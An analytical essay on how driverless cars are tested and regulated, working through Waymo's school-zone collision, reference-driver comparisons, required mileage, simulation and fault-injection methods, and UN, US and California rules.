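Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched her. It said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so the same car carries about 5.4 times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph (14²/6²).

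Waymo did not publish the response time behind the 14 mph figure or the distance at which the girl came into view, but a rough calculation suggests the claim is plausible. If the car and the person both brake at 7.6 m/s², the full braking in the UN model, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.3 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.2 metres. The person would therefore have started braking about 2.1 metres further along the road. At 17 mph that is a delay of 0.28 seconds, and a computer could plausibly respond that much sooner than an attentive person.

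### Was 17 mph slow enough?

Waymo's comparison puts an attentive driver in the same situation as its car, already going 17 mph when the girl appeared. A careful driver might have slowed down before then. The federal inquiry, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), examines whether the car showed "appropriate caution" before that moment, given that it was near a school at drop-off time with children around.

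The Waymo would probably have avoided hitting her if it had been travelling slightly slower. It braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact. If a car brakes at a constant rate, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over the same distance, whatever its initial speed. Here the square fell by 17² − 6² = 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so a Waymo travelling at 15 mph that began braking just as hard at the same spot would have stopped before it reached her.

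The attentive human driver would have benefited too. The following estimates assume that the girl came into view at the same distance in each case, and that the driver took one second to start braking and then braked as before.

| Speed when the girl came into view | Person's speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 8 mph |
| 13 mph | No collision |

With response times between 0.75 and 1.5 seconds, the middle figure ranges from about 9 to 5 mph, and the person travelling at 13 mph still stops in time. Waymo's car can therefore outperform an attentive driver and still do worse than a careful one, who could have avoided the collision with ordinary reactions by being more cautious beforehand. Waymo's faster reactions only made the collision less severe.

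The speed limit isn't enough to show whether the car was driving carefully. The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably exceeding the lower limit moments before the crash. That is possible, but the car had recently turned at a stop sign, and gentle acceleration after leaving the zone would have been enough to put it 2 mph over the lower limit. NTSB's account doesn't give the car's speed inside the zone.

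The two agencies also describe the scene differently. According to NHTSA's notice, written within days of the crash, the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to NTSB, both the SUV and the vehicle she got out of were in the queue for the stop sign. A careful driver would treat a queue of cars outside a school at 8:30 in the morning as a strong sign that children may be getting out.

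Neither investigation has publicly settled these questions yet. NTSB was still working on the probable cause in September 2026. NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones, choose a speed there and detect groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, so outsiders can't tell whether the software allowed for the school.

Required behaviours could fill this gap in the test. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that simulated tests mostly measure collision avoidance and cover little of good driving more generally. They propose a framework for scoring driving behaviour in tests and on the road after release. An examiner could apply the idea to the Santa Monica street by sending the car along it with and without a queue, during and outside school hours, and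 recording its speed when no child steps out. Driving instructors could then do the same runs. If they slowed to 12 mph beside the queue and the car didn't, the examiner would have found a lack of caution without putting anyone in danger.

### Which failures the comparison can reveal

Comparison with a reference driver works well for finding late responses, a human error that driverless cars might share. It can also reveal excess speed and close following, but only if the reference driver sets its own speed and following distance. Otherwise, the reference driver starts at the driverless car's speed and distance, with any disadvantage they create.

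Kusano and colleagues give an example in which the result for NIEON, the reference driver, depended partly on how the ADS had approached. One software release braked lightly and passed close to a crossing pedestrian. The next release braked harder and earlier, which was more cautious but led to more simulated collisions. The change also altered when NIEON began its own evasive manoeuvre. Letting NIEON drive the whole approach, starting well before the hazard appears, would avoid this problem, but engineers would then need a model of how careful people choose their speed as well as one of how they react.

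Machine-specific failures are harder to find because the tests must include the situation that triggers them. If Uber had compared its Tempe software with an attentive driver when a person was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk, the software would have done far worse, but it might have passed if every pedestrian in the tests had used a crosswalk.

Waymo's test covers only emergencies that other road users start. It deliberately excludes faults such as a broken sensor, which the company tests separately. A stopped school bus or a row of cones is not such an emergency, so a car could pass the whole test and still drive past both.

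Waymo also limits how many test scenarios are easy for NIEON, because easy scenarios rarely separate a good driver from a poor one. This makes sense for measuring emergency skills, but many machine-specific failures occur in scenes that people find easy. Li and colleagues tested eight autopilots, and five of them passed harder cases but failed easier ones. Waymo relies on other methods to find such failures, including replaying recorded driving with new software.

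Scoring by group can hide a failure even when the test set includes the relevant scenario. The 35 groups average about 370 scenarios each. Suppose ten scenarios in one group involve wheelchair users, and the ADS hits all ten while NIEON avoids them. The ADS still passes if it has at least ten fewer collisions than NIEON in the rest of the group and does as well on serious injuries. Waymo reasonably does not require the ADS to beat NIEON in every scenario, since NIEON always gets the best of three manoeuvres. But it could give regulators a list of every scenario in which NIEON avoided a collision and the ADS did not, which would make a cluster of collisions with wheelchair users easy to spot.

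The largest gap is the situations that nobody thought to include. Before the San Francisco and Phoenix launch, Waymo reviewed 419 cases in which a test driver had taken control and simulation showed that the car would otherwise have been in a collision started by another road user. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of these, or 25%. In 46 of those, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not anticipated. Waymo added new scenarios in response, but could do so only because its test drivers had happened to encounter those situations.

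## Can tests find failures that nobody listed in advance?

Driving on real roads, where events aren't scripted, can expose a driverless car to situations that no engineer thought of. But serious failures are so rare that a car must drive an enormous distance without one before that record is much evidence of safety.

### How many miles are enough?

In 2016, when Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles themselves, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to go. They started from the US death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with exactly that rate has the following chance of driving *n* miles without a death:

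chance of no deaths = (1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ ≈ e^(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × *n*)

To claim with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, one needs a record that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would achieve by luck no more than 5% of the time. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the exponent has to reach about 3:

*n* ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years, or about 275 million miles, without a fatal crash to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would require only 3.9 million miles.

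Fleets are far larger now. Waymo has more than 4,000 robotaxis and added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Fraga (2026) reported in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that it had passed 300 million autonomous miles by late October. That exceeds the 275 million-mile requirement, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and each death raises it.

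| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

At least three fatal crashes have involved Waymo's cars. In the Arizona crash of September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and a passing driver hit him and fled, according to tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The Waymo does not seem to have been at fault, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. If each of the three crashes killed one person, Waymo would need about 711 million miles to show that its death rate is lower than the human rate.

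The national rate is probably too strict a standard, though. It counts a death in a two-car collision once and divides by both cars' miles, whereas a robotaxi company's rate divides the same death by the robotaxi's miles alone. The IIHS figures for human drivers in Waymo's cities count each vehicle separately and give about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. Measured against that rate, a fleet with three fatal crashes needs about 352 million miles, which Waymo could reach within months if it has no more fatal crashes.

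Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers can take much longer than showing that they are no worse. A fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human rate would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference.

All these figures assume that the fleet's death rate stays the same, but companies keep changing the software. Suppose a fleet drives 300 million miles without a death, then switches to a new release and drives another 20 million, also without a death. If the new release is different enough that the old miles no longer count, the 20 million show only that its death rate is below about 15 per 100 million miles, nearly 14 times the human rate. How much the old miles count depends on what changed. If the release only corrected a street name on the map, nearly all of them would still count. Waymo's August 2025 release, by contrast,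 introduced the school-bus fault, which had not appeared in millions of earlier miles.

### Many rare faults or a few common ones

Driving on roads can also reveal unknown faults. If a fault occurs on average once in 10 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering it.

How well testing finds unlisted failures depends on how many faults there are. Imagine two companies whose fleets each have one dangerous failure per million miles. The first fleet has ten faults that each appear once in 10 million miles, and the second has 1,000 faults that each appear once in a billion. After 10 million miles, each company has seen about ten failures and then repaired every fault it found. The first has removed about 63% of its risk. The second has probably found ten different faults and removed only 1%, so it can expect about ten more failures in the next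 10 million miles.

The two companies can tell which position they are in by counting repeats. A result that the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed gives a simple estimate:

chance that the next failure is a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all failures seen

For the first fleet this comes to about 37%, and for the second about 99%. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort failures into kinds, but it quantifies the unknown, and a regulator could ask for it. Waymo produced a similar kind of figure before its San Francisco launch, when it found that its scenarios missed 25% of the conflicts its test drivers had met. This suggests that the list was far from complete at that stage.

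### Making danger more common

Simulated cars can drive far more miles than real ones, but if a simulator copies ordinary traffic faithfully, nearly every simulated trip is uneventful too. Accelerated simulation makes dangerous situations more common and then corrects for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Each result gets a weight:

weight = natural probability of the situation / its probability in the test

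If a lorry drops its load just ahead of the car once in a million trips, and engineers put this event in one test in ten, each test that includes it has a weight of 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻¹, or 10⁻⁵. Out of 10,000 tests, about 1,000 will include the falling load. If the car crashes in 50 of them, the estimated rate of such crashes is 50 × 10⁻⁵ / 10,000, which is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per trip, or one in 20 million trips. An ordinary simulation would need 20 million trips, on average, to produce one such crash.

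The other 9,000 tests are ordinary trips. The engineers have made these slightly rarer than in reality, so each has a weight of about 1.1. A single crash in one of them would count more than 100,000 times as much as a crash under a falling load, and would raise the estimate to about one crash in 9,000 trips. Even if none of them ends in a crash, the engineers can't rule out a crash rate of one in 3,000 on such trips. The figure of one in 20 million therefore covers only the danger they chose to emphasise. This seriously limits the method's ability to find machine-specific failures, many of which occur in scenes that look easy.

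Importance sampling can give an unbiased estimate of the crash rate in the simulated world, but the real rate may be quite different. Weighting can't correct for situations the simulator leaves out. If it never produces a chain hanging across a car park, chains add nothing to the estimated crash rate, even if the car would hit every one. The estimate also depends on the probabilities the simulator uses. If lorries drop their loads ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the estimated rate of crashes caused by dropped loads will be a tenth of what it should be.

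### The Michigan tests

Researchers at the University of Michigan have built a test around this technique that an outside examiner could run without access to a company's software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of testing Autoware, an open-source driving system.

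The first part resembles a driving licence test and covers 14 skills, such as following another car or turning left across traffic. The researchers used recordings of real traffic to decide which cases to include for each skill. For the cut-in test, for example, they extracted 11,701 occasions when one vehicle moved in front of another. They graded each case by how hard the car would have to brake, ran it three times, and failed the system on that skill if it collided even once.

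Autoware passed six of the 14 tests. It did badly on some of the others.

| Skill that Autoware failed | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Responding to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that strays into its lane | 71% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning left | 56% |
| Responding to a vehicle joining a roundabout | 46% |
| Turning right | 32% |
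| Joining a roundabout | 7% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning right | 3% |
| Turning left across traffic | 3% |

When the pedestrian used a crosswalk, Autoware had no collisions in 150 runs, so testing only crosswalks would have missed the problem. The Uber crash in Tempe was similar, in that the car's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Autoware can't have failed to detect the pedestrians, because the researchers bypassed its perception software and gave it the exact position of everything around it. The fault must lie in how it predicted their movements or planned its response.

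The licence-style test can still overlook failures in very easy cases. Liu and colleagues left out "trivial" cases, where the car has to do little or nothing. They also assumed that a system that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and applied this assumption more widely to easy cases than to hard ones. The assumption is sensible for people, but Li and colleagues found that it is not sensible for every autopilot.

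The second part searches for failures that nobody listed. The system drives laps of a simulated town with traffic lights and roundabouts, surrounded by simulated human drivers. At each moment, each of these drivers has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjusted these chances until the simulated traffic had a realistic mix of crashes. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan.

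To speed up the test, the software finds moments when a nearby vehicle could cause a crash and makes that vehicle more likely to do something dangerous. The weights then correct the crash rate for this added danger. Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate. This comparison may somewhat overstate the gap, because people don't report every minor bump and some of Autoware's crashes were at low speed. But even if human drivers had reported only one crash in ten, Autoware would still have crashed about 100 times as often.

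Liu and colleagues describe three problems that the laps exposed:

- When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.
- On a roundabout where it had priority, Autoware did not slow down for vehicles that were clearly about to push in. It responded only once they were in its path, which led to several crashes.
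- At a green light, Autoware stopped in the junction for a vehicle approaching from the side. It predicted that the vehicle would keep going, although that vehicle had a red light.

The second problem resembles a human driver insisting on his right of way. The third has no obvious human counterpart, because an attentive person uses the traffic light to predict what other drivers will do. Autoware's manual already listed the third as a known limitation, so it was also less of a discovery than the others. The roundabout fault is the best evidence that this kind of test can find failures nobody had thought to look for. It made the car stop rather than crash, so a tester who looked only at the crash rate would have missed it.

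Autoware failed so often that 3,500 laps were enough to test it, but in a robotaxi that crashes far less often, a fault that appears once in a million laps would probably not show up. The test also concentrates on situations that are dangerous for people, because the software chooses which nearby vehicle to make more dangerous by estimating how likely a human driver in the tested car's place would be to crash. If a robotaxi has trouble in a scene that people find easy, the test will produce that scene no more often than ordinary traffic does. Engineers could reduce this problem by running a first round of tests, then using the robotaxi's own mistakes to choose the situations for the next.

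The simulated hazards also come from human error. The researchers based them on the categories in the federal survey behind the 94% figure, such as recognition and decision errors. This is a good way to test whether a car can cope with bad drivers, but simulating driver errors will never produce a flooded road or a police officer directing traffic.

The researchers also tried both tests with real cars on the university's track. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving, its supervised system, faced a robotic platform carrying a dummy car in one scenario and a dummy child in the other. The Tesla used its own sensors and passed all ten cases. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a car that failed a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time. In the other trial, a Lincoln running Autoware drove around an otherwise empty track while a computer fed it the positions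 of virtual vehicles, so a crash would not endanger a second vehicle or its driver. One of the virtual vehicles ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but hit it.

### Corrupting what the car perceives

The Michigan researchers gave Autoware perfect information about its surroundings. In fault injection, engineers instead give a system wrong information or break one of its parts to see what happens. They have long tested computer hardware this way, for example by exposing chips to radiation.

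Nascimento and colleagues corrupted the output of a driverless car's perception software with six kinds of error, such as a phantom object or a region in which the car detects nothing. This meant they didn't have to reproduce the endless causes of perception errors, such as low sun, a dirty lens or a person carrying plywood.

An insect on the camera and a fault in the image software may both produce a phantom object, so a test that inserts a phantom object covers both. Engineers only have to foresee the effects, which are far fewer than the causes. Some earlier methods could only alter objects already in the scene, so they could hide a pedestrian but couldn't add one that wasn't there.

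This approach is suited to testing for the weakness seen in Uber's, Cruise's and Waymo's cars, which lost track of people they had already detected. An examiner could let a car detect a pedestrian or a police officer, delete that person from the car's data for two seconds, and see whether the car drives on. She could repeat this at every stage of a turn, a stop or a pullover. Cruise might have learned this way that its car would pull over with someone underneath it.

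Fault injection shows how dangerous an error is, but not how often it happens. A company can find the frequency only by checking its perception software against recordings of real driving. Suppose this check shows that a car loses track of a pedestrian for two seconds once every 10,000 miles, and fault injection in simulation shows that 2% of these lapses lead to a collision. The car would then have one such collision every 500,000 miles.

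Some failures don't fit any of the six errors. For example, a car can detect a school bus in the right place but misread its lights. The method also works only if one part of the system passes a list of objects to another. The purest end-to-end designs don't do this, so engineers would have to alter the camera images instead, and would again need the long list of causes.

### Running new software silently

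Engineers can also test new software on real roads without letting it drive, a method known as shadow mode. The new version receives the same sensor data as the version in control and decides what it would do, but its decisions never reach the steering or brakes. The computer records when the two versions disagree. This exposes the new software to whatever happens on the road without its mistakes endangering anyone.

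Running new software silently while the existing software drives could have helped reveal Waymo's school-bus fault, which led to about one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Waymo's fleet now drives roughly 4 million miles a week. If every car had run the faulty release silently for a week at that pace, the fleet would have met about three situations like those that led to citations, with a 96% chance of at least one. Each time, the software in control would have waited for the bus while the silent version planned to move off.

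Engineers would still have to notice the failures among the disagreements between the two versions. If the versions disagree once every 100 miles, usually over something trivial like when to change lanes, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week produces 40,000 disagreements in that week. Engineers need a way to rank them, perhaps starting with every case in which the new version would have moved near people while the old one stayed still.

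Silent running misses two other kinds of failure. As with replayed recordings, the software's decisions don't affect what happens next, so engineers can catch a first mistake but not the later ones it would cause. They also can't find a fault that both versions share, as Waymo's old and new releases may have shared the closed-freeway fault.

A shared fault would show up if a person were driving, because the silent software would try to enter the closed lane and the person would not. Many of the disagreements would come from the person's mistakes, such as rolling through a stop sign when the software would have stopped. Agreements would also be informative, because software that would have rolled through the same stop signs may have inherited the habit.

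### Giving people and cars the same scenes

A direct test of whether driverless cars repeat human errors would give people and an automated driving system the same scenes and record which ones each fails. Geirhos and colleagues did this with still pictures and found that people and image-recognition networks had largely different weaknesses. Running driving software in a human-driven car, without letting it control the car, comes close to such a test.

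None of the driving tests compares real people with a driverless system in the same scenes. Li and colleagues tested eight autopilots at the same junctions, but no people. The Michigan researchers compared Autoware with the human crash rate, which can't show whether both would crash in the same places. Waymo compares its system with a computer model of an attentive driver in the same scenes, but the model has only the weaknesses Waymo gave it. Real people might freeze, misread a gesture or look the wrong way.

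A laboratory could run the comparison in a driving simulator. It would start a person and the system from the same saved moment, let each drive for ten seconds, and record a failure whenever either one crashed, forced someone else to brake hard or broke a traffic law. It would restart both for each scene because their situations differ once they make different choices. A thousand scenes would take each person a little under three hours of driving, spread over several sessions.

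The laboratory would then calculate error consistency, or kappa, for each pair. It should do this for pairs of people too, because people don't all fail on the same scenes either. In the following invented results, everyone fails 100 of the 1,000 scenes.

| Pair | Failures in common | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 40 | 0.33 |
| A person and system A | 35 | 0.28 |
| A person and system B | 12 | 0.02 |

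System A and a person score 0.28, close to the 0.33 for two people, so system A shares a person's failures nearly as often as another person does. System B shares 12 failures with a person, but chance alone would produce ten. Tests built from places where people crash would therefore work for system A but miss most of system B's failures.

This design also avoids a problem with crash rates, which Waymo says are hard to calculate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while paying attention. In a simulator, the researchers can track people's eyes and exclude any scene in which they looked away. They would probably exclude very few, because people concentrate when they know they are being tested. The researchers would therefore learn little about distraction or drowsiness unless they made some sessions long and dull.

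The simulated camera, lidar and radar data need to be realistic enough to cause the same errors in the system that real data do. If the simulated data are too clean, the system will look better than it is, and if they have other unrealistic features, it may fail in ways it never would on the road. The laboratory could check a sample of scenes on a track, using dummies and robotic platforms like the Michigan team's.

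The choice of scenes could easily decide the result, because scenes taken from police reports would be ones that people fail, and scenes taken from recall filings would be ones that the system fails. The laboratory should include some of each, along with a large random sample of ordinary driving, and report the three groups separately. The random sample would produce the fewest failures, but it is the only group in which a person or the system could fail in a scene that nobody had picked out as dangerous.

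## What regulators require before and after release

Regulators can't run every useful test themselves, so they must decide what evidence to demand from companies, and when. The UN's new rules rely mainly on a company's documented argument that its cars are safe. US federal regulators mostly act after a defect appears. California lets companies onto the road in stages and can withdraw its permission.

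### The UN framework

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted matching technical requirements in two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries, such as Japan and most of those in Europe, that approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a separate agreement, whose members include the US, China and Canada. The GTR doesn't bind companies until a member writes it into national law.

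Besides meeting the careful-driver standard, a manufacturer has several duties, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, both summarise:

- Run a safety management system (company procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the ADS) and open it to auditors.
- Test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulator is credible.
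- Write a safety case for the ADS.
- Fit a device that records safety-relevant data.
- Monitor the cars in service and report how they perform.

The rules contain few fixed tests. In March 2026 a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). That leaves a lot to the judgement of each approval authority. In a forum paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Britain pointed out that some requirements have no instructions for assessing them. The forum is writing guidance to help authorities apply the rules consistently, and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

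Regulation 185 was still a draft on 30 July, when a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect around 30 January 2027, and no authority can approve a car under it before then. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in roughly one month, which was far too early for Regulation 185.

The effect of GTR 26 depends on what each country does next. Vorano (2026) reported in *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* that Canada still has to develop its own rules. China published a mandatory national standard on 30 July. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. A Chinese delegate had told the forum that the national rules would follow the draft GTR but add more detail.

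In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA calls the UN rules the start of an evolving framework, not "definitive validation of this technology". The UN forum seems to agree, since it has already planned a second phase of work that will produce draft amendments by January 2029. Topics include remote assistance, priority vehicles, people directing traffic and end-to-end systems. Waymo's cars have had trouble with the first three on public roads.

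### The United States

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no agency has to approve the vehicles before sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but not how an ADS drives. If state law allows it, a company can therefore put robotaxis with ordinary controls on the road without first showing NHTSA how they drive.

NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall once it suspects a defect. Its follow-up on crash reports contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Those totals include cases involving driver-assistance systems.

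The US voted for GTR 26, but that doesn't make it US law. Members are expected to start a national process to adopt some or all of a GTR, but can decline if they explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The GTR may also be hard to reconcile with US law, which requires federal safety standards to be objective. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants a standard under which a manufacturer "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements", according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), but a manufacturer can't be certain in advance that an official will find its safety case convincing.

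NHTSA therefore plans to define "behavioral competencies" and a test for each. It announced this work in March 2026 and said in July that it was speeding it up with a three-year, $5 million research consortium (*Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). Morrison hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, about six months before the consortium's three years would end. The law firm Sidley doubts that he will, noting in *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) that NHTSA has not yet proposed a rule. The group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety warned that the consortium should not replace binding requirements, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

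In the meantime NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. In October 2026 it gave the UN group a list of 15 possible chapters, including work zones, emergency responders, remote assistance, behaviour after a crash, safety cases and data monitoring. The list covers most of the failures that have embarrassed Cruise and Waymo. But NHTSA is taking comments until at least July 2027, and companies will not have to follow the updated guidance.

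NHTSA has more control over vehicles that need an exemption from existing standards, often because they lack controls for a human driver. In July 2026 it allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 such vehicles a year for two years. NHTSA can limit an exempted fleet to a small area and low speeds at first, then loosen or tighten the conditions as evidence comes in. It's odd that this scrutiny depends on a vehicle's equipment, since an unused steering wheel doesn't make the software safer.

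### California's permits

California requires a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy its cars. Under rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in April 2026, each phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The rules also tighten the requirements for safety cases and reporting, and robotaxi operators must separately satisfy the state's utilities commission (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

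The mileage requirement can keep out a plainly unready system. Autoware crashed once every 332 miles in the Michigan simulation, and at that rate it would crash or need rescuing about 150 times in each phase. But rare faults would usually go undetected. Waymo's school-bus fault led to about one citation for every 1.2 million miles, so 100,000 miles of testing would have had only about an 8% chance of producing a citation.

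California's main strength is its power to act after release. Particle.news' *California Lets Police Ticket Driverless Cars, Clears Testing for Autonomous Trucks* reports that repeated or serious violations can lead the DMV to limit a company's fleet or routes, or to suspend or revoke its permit. The November 2026 freeway ban, for example, left Waymo's city service running. Such limits are more precise than a ban on the whole fleet and faster than waiting for a recall remedy.

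Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and local officials can electronically close an area to driverless cars during an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Crews can call when a car is already blocking a fire engine, and a closure can keep more cars from entering the area. A bill in Congress would create similar duties nationwide, giving companies two minutes to comply with a closure, and would require NHTSA to set minimum standards within two years, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

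### Which failures each approach could catch

| Approach | Where regulators use or plan it | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test list | Planned US standards | Known faults that recur under the same conditions, such as a rolling stop at an empty junction | Unlisted situations and intermittent faults |
| Safety case | UN, California | Dangerous design decisions, such as pulling over without checking for a trapped person | Hazards that neither the company nor the reviewer imagines |
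| Staged release | California, US exemptions | Fairly common faults, while few cars are on the road | Rare faults and problems that arise only in large fleets |
| Monitoring in service | UN, US, California | Unforeseen faults, including those that arrive in an update | Anything that nobody records |

A fixed test works best when the same scene always produces the same mistake. Suppose a car wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 500, depending on small differences in the traffic. A test with 20 runs would catch this only about 4% of the time. Companies could also tune their software to a published test. To make this harder, an examiner could publish the type of scene and the pass mark but choose the exact positions and timings on the day. Manufacturers would then have less of the certainty that Morrison wants.

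A safety case can cover the causes of a car's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. A reviewer worried about errors learned from human drivers could ask how many of the recorded drivers stopped fully at stop signs, what the company did about those who didn't, and how the car behaves after retraining. A road test can show that the car rolls through stop signs, but usually not why. The weakness of a safety case is that the company writes it and wants it to succeed. Waymo used safety cases but still released the software with the school-bus fault.

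How well a staged release works depends on how long each stage lasts. Waymo's robotaxis drive roughly 1,000 miles each per week. At that pace, 50 cars would take about 24 weeks, on average, to encounter a fault that appears once in 1.2 million miles, while 2,500 cars would encounter it about twice a week. A company that expanded from 50 cars to 2,500 after three months would more likely than not discover the fault only after expanding. Some failures, such as a queue for remote assistance during a power cut, can't appear in a small trial.

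### Should the public be part of the test?

All these systems rely to some extent on evidence from public roads. One defence is that no test before release can fully replace this evidence, and that keeping safer cars off the road also leads to avoidable crashes. We similarly license new human drivers after a short test, and police and insurers discover their remaining weaknesses once they are on the road.

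The comparison with teenage drivers is limited. A reckless teenager endangers himself and people on the roads he uses, but a fault shared by many driverless cars can endanger people in several cities, with no risk to an occupant when the car is empty. The company may also learn of the fault from an injury.

How much the public risks depends on how quickly the company finds and repairs a fault:

expected events before repair = events per mile × miles driven per week × weeks until repair

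Suppose a fault causes one illegal pass of a school bus per 1.2 million miles, and the company takes eight weeks to repair it, as Waymo did after the first known case. In that time, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would illegally pass about 27 buses. A fleet of 100 cars driving 100,000 miles a week would probably pass one or none. Both fleets' operators are relying on evidence gathered after release, but the larger fleet exposes the public to far more risk.

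It also matters whether the company could have found the fault some other way. It seems reasonable for a company to learn on the road how often its robotaxis hesitate at green lights, as long as the fleet is small and the cars don't hesitate in front of a lorry. Finding out on the road whether they reliably stay stopped for a school bus is much harder to justify, because the company can test this beforehand and the first serious failure could kill a child.

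### What monitoring needs to record

Learning from public roads also depends on someone collecting the right evidence. IIHS found Waymo's crash record encouraging, but the institute's president, David Harkey, said the present US system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

The biggest gap is mileage. NHTSA received 517 reports of ADS crashes from mid-June to the end of 2025, but that number means little without the miles driven. Besides providing the breakdown that Teoh and colleagues want, operators would need to report their miles by software release so that a bad update stands out. NHTSA is drafting a rule to make crash reporting permanent, which would be an obvious place to require this mileage data.

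Crashes are too rare to give much early warning, so regulators are also considering near misses. In October 2026 the European Commission shared research with the UN group based on recordings of human drivers, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. One measure, the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883).

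That score is less useful than it sounds, because nearly all driving is normal. A measure with this score might flag 80% of the stretches that lead to a crash and 20% of those that don't. If one stretch in 100,000 leads to a crash, the measure would raise about 25,000 false alarms for every crash it caught. The measure could still show that a fleet has started following other cars more closely since the last update.

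Close following is a human habit, though, and a measure developed from human crashes may miss other failures. For example, it could miss a robotaxi driving past a stopped school bus on an empty road, because the car has plenty of space ahead of it. To catch machine-specific failures, companies would need to count other events, such as each time the software loses track of a person it had detected, or the car stops for a police officer and then moves off without a new signal. Much of this information should already be in the car's records.

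The car's records are less reliable for traffic violations. A car that misreads a 30 km/h sign as 50 and drives at 50 will log its speed as legal, so monitoring also needs sources outside the car, such as school bus cameras and police officers. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told ABC7 News that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company and that what matters is what happens next. A regulator that counted violations per mile could make a company run fewer cars when the rate rose.

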